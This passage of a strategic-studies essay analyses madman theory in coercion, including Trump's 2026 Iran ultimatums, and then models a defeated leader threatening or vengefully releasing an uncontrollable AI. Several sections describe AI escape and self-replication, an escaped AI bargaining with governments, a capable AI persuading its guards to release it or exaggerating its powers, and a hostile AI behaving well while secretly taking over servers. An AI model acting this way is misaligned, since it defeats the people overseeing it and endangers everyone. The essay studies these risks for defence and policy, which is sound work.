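These cases illustrate the theory more than they test it. McManus picked leaders who fitted her categories, and she acknowledges that other things affected each outcome. Britain, for instance, was poorly prepared for war in 1938.

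### What the statistics and experiments show

McManus compared many more leaders in a statistical study, *Crazy like a Fox?* (2021). She measured their reputations by searching news reports for words that suggest madness, then adjusted for how much coverage each leader would normally get, as the online appendix explains. She looked at how often other states started disputes with these leaders and whether the targets of their threats resisted.

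McManus found that a reputation for madness weakens general deterrence, meaning other states are more likely to challenge the leader. In crises, it sometimes hurts too, though it may help under certain conditions. She attributes the harm to the difficulty of promising peace. According to CEIBS's *Crazy Like a Fox?*, a summary of her research, this difficulty is greatest when the reputation is very strong. She also published a correction because she had miscoded the variable for the two sides' relative strength. The error affected all the main results, but she reports that most of the changes left her conclusions intact.

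News reports are an imperfect measure of a leader's reputation for madness, because journalists are more likely to call a leader mad if his country is already in conflict with theirs. Hostility could therefore produce both the reputation and the disputes. Statistical controls can reduce this problem but probably can't remove it.

Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, whose 2017 book on nuclear coercion McManus discusses, are sceptical for a different reason. They found that Nixon, Khrushchev and North Korea's leaders never convinced their opponents that they were mad enough to carry out their nuclear threats. In their data on 210 coercive threats between 1918 and 2001, nuclear-armed states succeeded about a fifth of the time and other states just under a third. Nuclear states may have made more difficult demands, but these figures are no evidence that the ability to cause a catastrophe is enough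 to win concessions.

Experiments give the theory more support. In three laboratory experiments published in 2013, Marwan Sinaceur and his colleagues found that people conceded more to a negotiator who switched between emotions than to one who was consistently angry. But the participants were bargaining over ordinary deals and had no reason to fear an attack after they agreed. In five survey experiments on international crises, published in 2023, the political scientist Joshua Schwartz found that perceived madness gave a leader a limited advantage against foreign opponents but reduced the leader's support at home, which could cancel the benefit. Schwartz's respondents were members of the public reading short invented scenarios, while a real government has advisers, intelligence reports and years of dealings with the leader.

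These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies examine different parts of the process. In an experiment, researchers tell participants that the leader is mad. The leaders in Sechser and Fuhrmann's cases had to persuade sceptical governments, and mostly failed. McManus's statistics cover leaders who had acquired the reputation and then had to deal with neighbours worried about the next crisis as well as the present one. A leader can therefore gain from seeming mad in a single confrontation but lose from it over several years.

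### Trump's deadlines for Iran

In 2016, while running for president, Donald Trump told the *New York Times* that "we need unpredictability" in foreign policy. Ten years later he was at war with Iran and demanding that it reopen the Strait of Hormuz. By 22 March he had issued an ultimatum about Iran's power plants. On 7 April the Associated Press article *Trump warns a 'whole civilization will die tonight'* (Mroue, Gambrell et al., 2026) referred to his "latest deadline", so there had been earlier ones.

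His language became more extreme as this deadline approached. On Easter Sunday, 5 April, he told the Iranians to open the strait or they would be "living in Hell", according to Wake Up To Politics' *Two Ways to Look at the Iran Ceasefire*. At 8:06 a.m. on 7 April he wrote that "a whole civilization will die tonight, never to be brought back again", unless Iran made a deal by 8 p.m. He said he did not want this to happen but it probably would. He gave no details, AFP reported in Citizen Digital's *Trump warns 'whole civilization will die' in Iran if ultimatum expires* (2026), but he had already threatened to bomb bridges and power plants. Iranian officials urged young people to form human chains around the plants.

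Trump announced the two-week ceasefire at 6:32 p.m., according to a column in the Daily Herald. He also said Iran had proposed a "workable" peace plan, the AP's Madhani, Weissert and colleagues (2026) reported.

Commentators disagreed about whether Trump's threats against Iran had worked. The columnist Austin Bay wrote in *Trump's Art of the Ultimatum* (2026) that they had given Trump "maximum leverage". The political scientist Daniel Drezner argued in *The Beclowning of the Madman Theory* that the ceasefire was not an example of the theory at work. The Cato Institute's *Trump's Madman Diplomacy Isn't Working on Iran* pointed out that the threats had failed to open the strait, which had been open before the Americans and Israelis attacked. Gulf News' *Trump's Iran playbook* noted that Iran still had its leadership and an estimated 970 pounds (440 kg) of near-bomb-grade nuclear material.

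The ceasefire does not settle the question, because it could have had other causes. Iran had endured nearly six weeks of bombing. Pakistan was mediating, and its prime minister had publicly proposed almost exactly this exchange, a two-week extension of the deadline in return for a two-week opening of the strait. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that the two sides were still sending messages through mediators about five hours before the deadline. Trump also had reason to want a way out, because Iran had threatened to destroy energy and water plants across the Gulf if he attacked its power stations.

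A single ceasefire is weak evidence that the threats worked. Suppose an observer initially thought the threats were equally likely to influence Iran or make no difference. Suppose also that a ceasefire had a 70% chance if the threats worked and a 50% chance, because of mediation and exhaustion, if they didn't. After a ceasefire, he should raise his belief that the threats worked from 50% to about 58%. Any assessment of the threats should also count the ultimatums that did not produce a ceasefire.

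Later events don't help Trump's case much. Fighting resumed in June, and in December Iran was still refusing to open the strait. But a threat can bring about a truce that doesn't last, so this does not prove that the threat failed in April. Iranian records of what the country's leaders were willing to offer before and after the 8:06 a.m. post would be much better evidence.

The episode was also an odd test of madman theory, which is about threats that would ruin the country that carried them out, because the United States could have bombed Iran's bridges without endangering its own survival. Iran mainly had to judge whether Trump would accept the civilian deaths, the condemnation and the damage to his Gulf allies.

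### Madness and the losing leader

Nixon had to convince the Soviets that he would risk nuclear war over a distant country, even though he could lose the war in Vietnam and remain president. A leader facing total defeat has less need to act mad, because the enemy can already see that he has little to lose.

His promises are harder to believe. He may offer to spare an enemy city if the enemy halts its advance. But if the enemy agrees, he will keep his power and his weapons and will have learned that threatening a massacre works, so the enemy has to consider what he might demand next. Brazil fought Solano López to the death because its leaders thought his ambitions had no limit. A leader who expects to be dead or in prison soon also has no reputation to protect, so he loses little by breaking his word.

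If the enemy distrusts the promise enough, it may attack sooner. In the case of the leader who seemed eager to fight about everything, the enemy stood to lose 80 by refusing and 90 by giving in. If it would lose 60 on average by launching a surprise attack on his weapons, including the risk that some survive and he fires them, attacking first is its best choice. But if the weapons are well hidden, a surprise attack may lead to greater losses than waiting, so even a distrustful enemy has reason to hold back.

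A losing leader can make his promise to stop threatening the enemy more believable by demanding something he needs only once. For example, he could ask for safe passage into exile and offer to hand over his weapons before he boards the plane. The enemy would not have to trust his character, because he would have nothing left to threaten with, but he would have to trust the enemy not to arrest him once he was disarmed. A demand to stay in power is much harder to settle this way, since he would want to keep the weapons that protect him.

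The enemy can also try to reach the people who would have to carry out the order. Nixon's officials diluted some of his instructions, but they risked little more than their jobs. Officers serving a doomed ruler risk being shot for disobedience, but the more convincingly he shows he would sacrifice everyone, the more reason they have to accept an offer of amnesty and remove him.

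## Threatening to release an uncontrollable AI

A losing leader who gives up his nuclear weapons before going into exile can let the victor's inspectors count the warheads. He could not give up an AI system as convincingly, because a trained model is a set of computer files and he might have kept a copy. An AI would therefore be harder to use as a bargaining chip than a nuclear arsenal, even if it could do as much harm.

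The leader tells the enemy that unless it halts its advance, he will release an AI system that nobody could then direct or stop. Nobody appears to have published a study devoted to this threat. Researchers have written about governments that sabotage one another's AI projects, and about AI systems that escape and make deals with governments, but their arguments only partly apply to a leader who is losing a war.

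The threat works only if five things are true:

1. The leader has a sufficiently capable system.
2. Nobody could reverse its release.
3. The harm would reach the enemy.
4. The enemy believes all this.
5. The system would stay locked up if the enemy held back.

### Getting such a system

Few leaders facing total defeat would have built one of the most capable AI systems themselves. American and Chinese companies develop most of these systems in very large data centres. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, a paper posted in December 2025, gives middle powers only a slim chance of competing with the superpowers. A country losing a war may also be short of electricity, and the enemy may already have bombed its data centres.

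A weaker state could steal a system instead. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) warns that rivals might steal the research and results of an American project to build superintelligence (AI that surpasses humans in nearly every domain). It notes that even the wartime atomic bomb project leaked key information to the Soviet Union. A thief who copies a model does not need to repeat the training, but still needs many specialised chips to run a large one.

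A superpower that had fallen behind in AI could make the threat more plausibly. It would have advanced systems of its own, and it might be losing because the enemy's were better. The researcher Carl Shulman discussed this kind of imbalance with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023, in *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*. He thought AI might become good enough at reading sensor data to find hidden nuclear submarines and mobile missile launchers. A government that could no longer rely on its nuclear weapons would have reason to look for another last resort. But the enemy could also use its better AI to hunt down whatever that government released.

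### Whether anyone could stop it

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents under evaluation had reached other organisations' computer systems without authorisation. The companies contained the incidents. These cases make an accidental release easier to imagine, but they did not involve an uncontrollable AI, since the developers could still shut the agents down.

To escape recall, a system would probably have to copy itself to new computers faster than people could shut down the old ones. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that the best models succeeded in about 60% of its self-replication tests, up from about 5% in 2023. The tests covered separate steps in simplified settings, and the institute thought a real-world attempt was unlikely to succeed. This fits the Singapore Consensus's judgment that AI is not yet capable enough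 for a loss of control.

Even a far more capable system would depend on hardware at first. Shulman told Patel that people could physically destroy an AI's servers until it had its own infrastructure or controlled human society. He said there are a limited number of giant server farms and people can identify them. A leader who released a system that needed one of these sites would give the enemy a target. A smaller system could hide on more machines, but it would probably be less dangerous.

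On present evidence, a leader who made this threat in 2026 would probably be bluffing or mistaken about what his system could do. That could change within a few years, because the relevant abilities are improving quickly.

### Where the harm would fall

The leader could not choose the system's targets. The system would start on computers he could reach, so it might do its first damage in his own country. It might also harm neutral countries, or do very little.

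The enemy might still be more exposed than the leader. A rich country that depends on computers for its banking, power supply and weapons has more to lose than a besieged state whose networks have already failed. A superpower that threatened another superpower would not have this advantage.

The system might also bargain rather than destroy. Shulman imagined an escaped AI that offered governments advanced technology in exchange for workers, server farms and protection. He thought countries lagging behind in AI would offer the most in return, and gave North Korea, China and Russia as examples. Some of the benefits could be immediate and easy to check. Along with the offer, the AI could threaten mass death and warn each government that another might accept if it refused.

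Patel hoped that no government would be stupid enough to accept. Shulman replied that the AI would have plenty of arguments, such as that it would give up little by treating its partners well. He later cited the Spanish conquest of the Aztec empire as a precedent. Small bands of Spaniards overthrew the empire largely with the help of local peoples who resented it. These allies made up the overwhelming majority of the forces, and the Spaniards gradually subjugated them too.

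Shulman was describing AI far beyond anything that existed in 2023, in a world where people had already lost control of the computers meant to restrain it. But if he is right about how such a system would behave, a leader who released it could not count on it to attack his enemy. It might offer the enemy its services in exchange for chips and electricity, because a victorious industrial power would have more of both than a ruined state.

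The AI might also approach the leader before he released it and promise to save him in return for its freedom. With only weeks to live, he would have little reason to refuse. He would then be gambling for resurrection, and the enemy could not stop him by offering slightly better surrender terms.

The enemy would also find it hard to deter the system after release. Shulman suggested that an AI might care little about losing individual copies of itself, since developers routinely create and delete copies during training. It could accept a war that destroyed most of the world if a few copies survived with the machinery to rebuild. He said that rebuilding this way would require extremely advanced technology, because making advanced chips currently takes huge supply chains. Until an AI could manage without those supply chains, it would have a reason to keep human industry going.

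### Comparison with nuclear weapons

Kahn's six criteria for a deterrent, which he used to reject the doomsday machine, show where an uncontrollable AI differs from a nuclear arsenal.

| Criterion | Nuclear arsenal | Uncontrollable AI |
|---|---|---|
| Frightening | Very, since everyone knows what happened to Hiroshima | Only to people who take the danger seriously |
| Inexorable | Largely, since no defence can reliably stop a big attack | Unknown, since the enemy might find and shut down the system |
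| Persuasive | Fairly, though the enemy may doubt the leader's will | Weak, since the enemy may also doubt that the weapon works |
| Cheap | No | Costly to develop, but cheap to copy |
| Not prone to accident | Good record so far, with some close calls | Probably poor |
| Controllable | Yes, until launch | Not after release, and perhaps not before |

Like Kahn's doomsday machine, an uncontrollable AI would be a flawed threat because the leader could not control it. Its effects would also be less certain than the machine's. Nobody has seen such a system act, so neither the leader nor his scientists could predict from experience what it would do.

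They could not predict when the harm would come either. Shulman thought a hostile AI that had secretly taken over its own servers might keep behaving well while people built more computers and robots for it. A general whose tanks are a day from the capital has little reason to stop for a danger that may appear in five years, especially if he expects his side's engineers to deal with it by then.

A nuclear power can prove that its weapons work by exploding one over empty land, as Dayan may have had in mind in 1973. A leader threatening to release an AI has no good equivalent. Releasing a weak system would prove nothing about the strong one, and releasing the strong one would carry out the threat and leave him nothing to bargain with. He could invite enemy experts to watch a test on sealed computers, but they might suspect a trick, and they would learn where the system was and how to fight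 it.

The enemy's intelligence services could not easily check such a claim. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials and developers with a model that had cost much less than its American rivals. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) cites this case to argue that a country's stock of chips and data centres is a poor guide to its progress, because better algorithms can matter as much. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* also lists the difficulty of observing thresholds among the first limits of the nuclear analogy. Both papers are about great powers watching each other in peacetime, and spies would have even less time to check a leader's claim made in the last month of a war.

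Theft is also a greater danger with an AI model than with a warhead. A thief who steals a warhead has only one, and its owner can see that it is gone, whereas someone who copies a model leaves the original in place, so the leader might never know. Even if he kept his promise not to release the system, a deserting officer, a foreign spy or a criminal gang could then release it.

Unlike a warhead, a capable AI might behave as if it had a preference about whether it was released. It might persuade its guards to let it out, or exaggerate its powers so that the leader relied on it more. The leader's scientists would struggle to detect this because they would be studying a system chosen for being hard to control.

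### How much the enemy has to believe

In the earlier calculation, an attacker gained 10 by winning and lost 100 if the doomsday device fired, so a chance of firing above about 9% was enough to deter him. With an AI, the attacker has to consider both the chance that the leader orders the release and the chance that the release does the threatened harm.

Suppose the enemy puts the chance that the leader would order the release at 30%, and the chance that it would then do the harm at 20%. The second figure already covers several doubts. It is roughly what the enemy gets if it sees a 60% chance that the system is capable enough, a 60% chance that nobody could stop it and a 55% chance that the harm would reach its own country. The combined chance of disaster is

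0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06,

or 6%. This is below 9%, so the attack is still worthwhile. On average it is worth 10 × 0.94 − 100 × 0.06 = 3.4.

An enemy that feared permanent, worldwide harm might put its loss at 1,000, which would be enough to deter it. The threshold falls to 10/1,010, or about 1%, far below the 6% chance, and the attack is worth 10 × 0.94 − 1,000 × 0.06, or about −51. At a 6% chance, any loss above about 157 would deter the enemy.

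The leader can therefore try to strengthen the threat by convincing the enemy that he means it, that the system works, or that the harm would be enormous. A claim about the size of the harm takes no effort to make, so the enemy should be suspicious of it. If a government gave in to every threat with a tiny chance of an enormous loss, anyone with a frightening story could extort something from it.

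Governments seem more likely to make the opposite mistake. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that policymakers who lack concrete evidence of superintelligent AI are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. An official who thought the combined chance was 0.5% would go ahead with the attack even at a loss of 1,000. If the chance was actually 6%, the leader's threat would have been serious but still have failed to prevent the attack.

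### What restraint would buy

These sums leave out the danger that remains if the enemy holds back. The leader would still have the system, and it could escape or somebody could steal it.

If the enemy would lose 1,000 in a disaster, attacking is worth about −51 to it. Holding back is better only if it leaves less than about a 5.1% chance of disaster. Since a release has a 20% chance of causing the disaster, the chance of release must be below about 25%, compared with 30% if the enemy attacks. The enemy should therefore stop only if stopping makes release noticeably less likely. The size of the disaster, which made the threat so powerful, now lowers the value of holding back as well as the value of attacking.

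The chance that the system escapes or is stolen also grows with time. If that chance were 5% each year, the cumulative chance would pass 25% in the sixth year. A truce that looked sensible in its first month could turn out to be a mistake if it left a weakened and isolated government guarding the system for a decade.

Exiling the leader would not end the danger, because he might have kept a copy of the AI. Inspectors might seize his largest computers, which would make a copy harder to run, but they could not prove that no copy existed.

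### Destroying the system first

An enemy that does not trust the leader's promise can try to destroy the system before he releases it. Suppose the system has a 10% chance of getting out if the enemy waits, and a released system has a 20% chance of causing a loss of 1,000. The average loss from waiting is then 20. Suppose the leader is 60% likely to release any copy that a strike misses. The average loss after a miss is then 120. Ignoring the smaller losses from the strike itself, the enemy should strike only if the chance of missing a copy is below 20/120, or one in six.

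The number of copies can determine whether the enemy should strike. If the strike has a 95% chance of destroying each copy, independently of the others, it destroys all of them about 86% of the time when there are three and about 81% of the time when there are four. The enemy should strike if there are three copies but wait if there are four. This gives the leader a reason to spread copies around, although each one gives a thief or a disloyal officer another opportunity.

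In 2025 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang proposed a system of deterrence based on such strikes, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). In the passage quoted by AI Frontiers, a state's bid for sole dominance in AI is "met with preventive sabotage by rivals". The sabotage could range from covert cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centres. Knowing this, each side would hold back from building superintelligence.

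Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is meant to stop a government from developing a system. A leader who threatens to release one already has it, so sabotage may come too late. MAIM also treats loss of control as an accident that a reckless project might cause, so it does not cover a leader who wants to use loss of control as a weapon.

Several critics doubt that MAIM would work even for its original purpose. The most detailed objections are in *Refining MAIM*, an essay by one author at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which researches the dangers of advanced AI. It lists seven conditions for successful deterrence and finds that MAIM has trouble meeting most of them. For instance, AI research becomes automated gradually, so a government can advance in small steps without ever clearly crossing a red line. The proposal also suggests that the threat of sabotage could force rivals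 to accept inspections, but that threat depends on being able to see when a rival crosses a red line, which is what the inspections are for.

The essay also argues that sabotage would probably only delay a project. If saboteurs spoil a training run, developers can return to an earlier version of the model. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have hit. In the war games the essay's author had seen, American and Chinese sabotage slowed AI development but never stopped it.

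Delay may be more useful against a leader facing total defeat. An army that expects to take his capital in three weeks only has to keep the system from running until then. Cutting the power to his data centres might be enough, unless he had already placed a copy abroad.

The attacker also has to know where to aim. AI Frontiers warns that a government might mistake a rival's ordinary cloud computing programme for a race to superintelligence and attack it, or miss a real breakthrough. If it suspects a breakthrough, it has to choose between waiting for better information and striking before it is too late. A mistaken strike in peacetime could start a war between nuclear powers, but if the two sides are already at war, raiding one more data centre adds relatively little risk, so an enemy is more likely to attack on weak evidence. A leader who bluffs about having such a system may therefore provoke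 an earlier attack.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that mutual sabotage requires AI projects to be secure enough to keep their systems from terrorists and criminals, but still open to monitoring and disruption by rival governments. A besieged state might meet neither requirement if its guards are deserting and its remaining engineers are working in a bunker that foreign agents haven't found.

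*Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that MAIM works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it, and that there is always someone who has not heard about it. It accepts that an unrestrained race would also raise the risk of escalation. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend the proposal on similar grounds. They expect capable states to threaten sabotage anyway when a rival's project seems to endanger their survival, and they want to turn that impulse into something more stable.

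### When the trailing power attacks

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* predicts what might happen if governments fail to agree on limits and AI takes over most of the work of improving AI. The leading country's advantage would keep growing, because the best system would also produce the fastest improvements. The race would end in one of three ways: one country dominates the world, people lose control of the AI, or a trailing power attacks.

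A government that is behind in a race to superintelligence becomes likely to attack once it can see that it will lose everything if it waits. It could face total defeat without having lost a battle. *The Manhattan Trap* cites a war game of such a race in which the runners-up regularly entered direct military conflict. It also points out that concentrating a project in a few places for security would make it easier to destroy in a single attack.

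The model's conclusions depend heavily on its assumptions, and players in a war game know that they face no real consequences. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* treats it as an open question whether China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States developed superintelligence alone. It argues that a country's reason to attack depends on how far behind it is, so one that stays close may have none. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that states are unlikely to start a preventive war, partly because the United States and China both have nuclear weapons. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests that America's adversaries might be tempted to start one, and discusses how the United States could reassure them, for example by writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules its AI systems follow.

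None of these works describes the trailing government threatening to release its own AI. That government would be better able to do so than most defeated leaders, because it would have advanced systems, working data centres and perhaps years to prepare. But it would still have its armed forces, and a successful attack on the leading country's data centres could preserve its position. Releasing an AI it could not control would not do that, so the threat would become more attractive only if an attack had failed or its generals had advised that one could not succeed.

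## Releasing an uncontrollable AI as an act of revenge

Suppose the threat has failed. Enemy troops are in the suburbs of the capital, nobody answers the leader's offers any more, and he still has a copy of the AI and a working connection to the outside world. If he released it now, he would be doing it to make the victors lose too, since it will not stop the army or improve his terms.

### What counts as a revenge release

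A release is purely an act of revenge only if defeat is certain, the leader has no threat left to make, and he wants the harm for its own sake. Two other kinds of release can look the same from outside. A leader may be gambling on rescue, perhaps because the system has promised to save him or because he hopes the chaos will force the enemy to withdraw. Or he may be carrying out an earlier threat, such as to release the system if the enemy crossed a certain river.

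A leader's behaviour before the release gives some clues to his motive. A leader gambling on survival would accept a safe way out if he trusted the offer, and would act while he still had something to save. If he is making a threat, he needs the enemy to hear it. A leader who wants revenge may tell nobody, and may even arrange the release for after his death, when it can no longer save him. A release after death doesn't prove revenge, because he might have set it up months earlier as a deterrent and never switched it off.

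*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) includes a fictional story about a desperate company. Robotics firms are fighting their own governments, and one firm secretly develops a lethal pathogen and a vaccine for its staff. When a government attacks another firm, the company releases the pathogen from drones and tries to trade the vaccine for its employees' safety. The bargaining fails and most of humanity dies. The company was gambling on survival rather than seeking revenge, but the result was worse than almost anything an avenger would intend.

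Critch and Tsimerman still class the story as intentional omnicide, the deliberate killing of all or almost all humans. They use that label whenever the disaster began with an intent to kill, even if the killers meant to harm only some of the victims. By that rule, a leader who released an AI to ruin one enemy and ended up killing nearly everyone would have committed intentional omnicide.

Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* covers catastrophes that result from human decisions about how to use AI, and excludes those in which an AI clearly acts against its operators' decisions. A revenge release has elements of both, because a person chooses to release the system but no one controls what it does afterwards. Researchers who study misuse and those who study loss of control could therefore each assume that the other group is dealing with it.

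### When a leader would prefer release

The preference model used earlier can be extended to this choice. As before, a is the weight the leader puts on his own nation's welfare and h the weight he puts on harming the enemy. Suppose a release has a chance q of ruining both nations, which cuts the welfare of each from 1 to 0. The leader loses a and gains h if that happens, so this part of the release is worth q(h − a) to him. Suppose it also has a chance r of saving him, which he values at V, and that surrender on good terms, such as a safe exile, is worth L. He prefers release when

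q(h − a) + rV > L.

The numbers in this example are invented. Let q be 0.5, a be 1, r be 0.05 and V be 2, and suppose the victor offers the leader nothing, so L is 0. A leader with h = 0.6 values release at 0.5 × (0.6 − 1) + 0.05 × 2 = −0.1, so he surrenders. A leader with h = 0.9 values it at +0.05, so he releases the system.

Both of these leaders care more about their own people than about hurting the enemy, so neither would release the system out of hatred alone. With no hope of rescue, a leader would release it only if h were above 1. A one in twenty chance of being saved lowers that threshold to 0.8, and the second leader then releases the system. If the victor also offers him an exile worth 0.2, the threshold rises to 1.2 and he surrenders instead.

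A leader with no hope of rescue and no offer has nothing to lose by trying, so he will release the system whenever h is greater than a, however unlikely it is to work. Once he has an offer, his doubts about the technology matter a great deal. If he has no hope of rescue but is offered an exile worth 0.2, h must exceed 1.4 for him to release a system with an even chance of causing ruin, and 3 if the chance is one in ten. A modest offer should therefore be enough to stop most leaders who doubt that their system would do much.

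Doubt has the opposite effect on a leader who hopes the system will save him. If he puts the chance of ruin at one in ten and still sees a one in twenty chance of rescue, the threshold for h falls to zero when he has no offer. He may release the system without hatred, because he thinks it will probably do his country no harm and might get him out alive.

A leader who expects a harsh peace finds release more attractive, just as he did demolition. Suppose the first leader, who previously surrendered, thinks occupation will cut his nation's welfare to 0.3 anyway. Release is then worth 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.3) + 0.1 = 0.25 to him, so exile worth 0.2 would no longer stop him. The victor might have to promise a tolerable peace for the leader's people as well as a refuge for him, and the leader would have to believe both promises.

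These sums omit the rest of the world. If the second leader, with h = 0.9, also puts a weight of 0.2 on neutral countries that the release would ruin, the value of the release to him falls from +0.05 to −0.05. Even slight concern for bystanders can be enough to stop him. But he could go ahead without hating them, simply because he failed to consider them, as angry people often do.

### People who want everyone to lose

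Most writing about who would destroy the world is about people who want that outcome for its own sake. Torres (2016) argues in *Agential Risks* that anyone who deliberately set out to cause human extinction would have to want everyone else dead and place no value on their own survival. Torres thinks this rules out most states and political terrorists, including North Korea and al-Qaeda, because they want to change humanity, not end it. Even kamikaze pilots died so that their own group would survive.

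Total defeat weakens this reassurance. A leader who expects to be hanged next month has little life left to protect, even if he was never suicidal before. He also doesn't need to want everyone dead, because he can release a system that might kill everyone while thinking only about the one country he hates. A leader whom Torres's test would exclude in peacetime could therefore be dangerous for a few weeks.

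*Who would destroy the world?* (Torres, 2016) describes several kinds of people who might want human extinction. Apocalyptic terrorists believe that the world must be destroyed to be saved, and some radical environmentalists might think the biosphere would be better off without humans. Negative utilitarians hold that morality aims to minimise suffering. The philosopher R. N. Smart pointed out in 1958 that on this view it seems right to blow up the world, since nobody would be left to suffer. Few heads of state hold any of these beliefs.

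People with a private grievance are closer to the defeated leader. In *Agential Risks*, Torres gives the example of Marvin Heemeyer, a Colorado welder who fought his town for years over zoning. In 2004 he armoured a bulldozer, spent more than two hours demolishing buildings, and then shot himself. Torres asks what such a man might do if he had a grudge against civilisation and a much more powerful machine. That is a fair question, but it is far from clear that Heemeyer himself would have wanted a weapon he could not control. Nobody else died, and sympathetic residents said he had gone out of his way not to hurt anyone.

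Critch and Tsimerman imagine similar motives in another of their stories. Some characters want to punish humanity for past genocides or environmental damage, and others feel that killing everyone would be the ultimate expression of power. A beaten ruler might likewise regard his nation's defeat as an unforgivable crime by the whole world, or see destruction as the only power he has left. These characters are fictional, however, and Critch and Tsimerman offer no evidence of how common such feelings are.

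In *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, Torres (2023) separates dangerous people's aims from their motives. The possible aims are killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilisation, setting off global violence or an apocalyptic war, and causing extinction. A leader who releases an uncontrollable AI to ruin one enemy has none of these aims, but he could bring about any of them.

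Torres also discusses the researcher Luke Kemp's idea of "Agents of Doom", which starts from the question of who would be most responsible for a global catastrophe. After a revenge release, the answer would have to include whoever built a system that nobody could stop and whoever let a failing government get hold of it. *who shapes global risk* observes that very few groups usually have the power to influence such dangers. Those groups are much easier to identify in advance than the one ruler who will turn out to be vengeful.

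### How rare the motive might be

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would act in ways that destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly themselves. He lists revenge for perceived injustices among their possible motives, along with ideological hatred, extortion, delusion and curiosity.

Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. So many people could destroy a city that some certainly would, even if very few wanted to. Rare motives matter much less when only a few people have the means. Bostrom writes that if just one in a million of the actors able to launch a nuclear first strike would choose to, it would not be so alarming for a handful of them to have the ability. He worries more about a handful of actors when ordinary motives,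 such as the fear that the other side will strike first, push them towards disaster.

Only a few governments are likely to have an uncontrollable AI at first, which reduces the risk. But a one in a million chance of release would be far too low an estimate for leaders facing total defeat, who have little left to lose personally and tend to be the ones nobody could remove from office. Suppose ten governments have such a system, each has a 2% chance per decade of facing total defeat, and 5% of leaders in that position would release it. The chance of at least one deliberate release is then about 1% per decade. If each of the ten leaders had only a one in a million chance of releasing it, the total would be about one in 100,000. Nobody knows the true figures, and the 5% is the hardest to estimate because so few leaders have been in a comparable position.

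A leader who releases an uncontrollable AI in the hope of being rescued is acting partly on an ordinary motive, the wish to stay alive. Such a release therefore belongs partly with the cases that worry Bostrom more, and it could happen under a normal ruler.

### Malevolent and fanatical leaders

In 2020 David Althaus and Tobias Baumann examined the risks from malevolent people, meaning those with strong narcissistic, manipulative, psychopathic or sadistic traits. They argued that such people often rise to power, citing Hitler, Stalin, Mao and Saddam Hussein, and that they may be overrepresented among political leaders because they tend to crave power.

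But malevolence alone does not predict a revenge release. Malevolent people are usually self-centred, so they have good reason to accept a safe exile, as Idi Amin did. They also like control. Writers who apply this research to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most kinds of thinking, mainly worry about a tyrant whose system does exactly what he wants. In one of their scenarios, a government afraid of losing a war steals such a system and uses it for a desperate attack on the world. A leader with that much control over his AI would have no reason to release an uncontrollable one instead.

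Ideological fanatics are certain of their beliefs, divide the world into good and evil, and accept any amount of violence in the struggle between them. Many are ready to die for the cause, and some believe the enemy deserves unlimited punishment. In online surveys, a worrying minority of ordinary people say they favour endless suffering for some wrongdoers, although answers to such abstract questions are weak evidence of how anyone would act.

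A fanatic may also treat an offer of exile as an insult. If accepting it would mean betraying something sacred, L is negative for him, and improving the offer may make matters worse. Offering exile, the victor's best way of preventing a release, would then fail with the leader most likely to want one.

Yet most fanatics want their cause to win, and a cause needs living followers. As Torres points out, the Islamic State could hardly rule the Middle East after annihilating humanity. Hitler's testament, which lists ministers and talks of rebirth, suggests that he too expected his movement to have a future. A fanatic might release an AI in the hope that it would carry on his struggle, but he would be gambling on behalf of his cause. A fanatic who believes the cause has died with his regime is more dangerous.

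Critics doubt that fanaticism explains as much violence as people who study it claim. The Mongols and the European colonial powers killed enormous numbers of people largely for conquest, and some critics think the deeper cause was the large imbalance of power. These critics would rather spread power widely than try to keep it in good hands. Defenders of the fanaticism theory reply that a dominant power can also keep the peace, so its values matter most, and that someone who only wants conquest is open to a deal.

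A conqueror who has lost everything has nothing to gain from a parting act of destruction, whichever side is right about history's great conquests. One of the critics accepts that ideology was to blame for Stalin's Great Purge because the purge was useless and self-destructive. Releasing an AI in revenge would also be useless and self-destructive, so fanaticism explains it better than it explains war in general. The critics' remedy of spreading power has a serious drawback here, because it could put uncontrollable systems into more hands and bring the world closer to Bostrom's scenario of easily made bombs.

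### How many people would have to help

The demolitions that Hitler ordered in 1945 needed thousands of people to carry them out, and each manager who quietly failed to act saved one mine or factory. Releasing an AI might need only an engineer who can copy the files and someone with the right passwords, so far fewer people would have the chance to disobey.

Having more helpers can make the order more likely to succeed if any one of them can carry it out alone. If ten people can each release the system and each has a 10% chance of being willing, the chance that at least one does it is about 65%, and a single refusal barely lowers it. But if five people must all cooperate and each has a 70% chance of obeying, the release goes ahead only about 17% of the time, because any one of them can stop it by refusing.

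The same arithmetic applies to mistakes. In *Who would destroy the world?*, Torres imagines 500 people who each have a doomsday button and a 1% chance per decade of pressing it by accident. The chance of disaster within the decade is about 99%. Such calculations assume that people act independently, but officers trapped in the same bunker would talk to one another, and might agree to refuse the order or persuade one another to carry it out.

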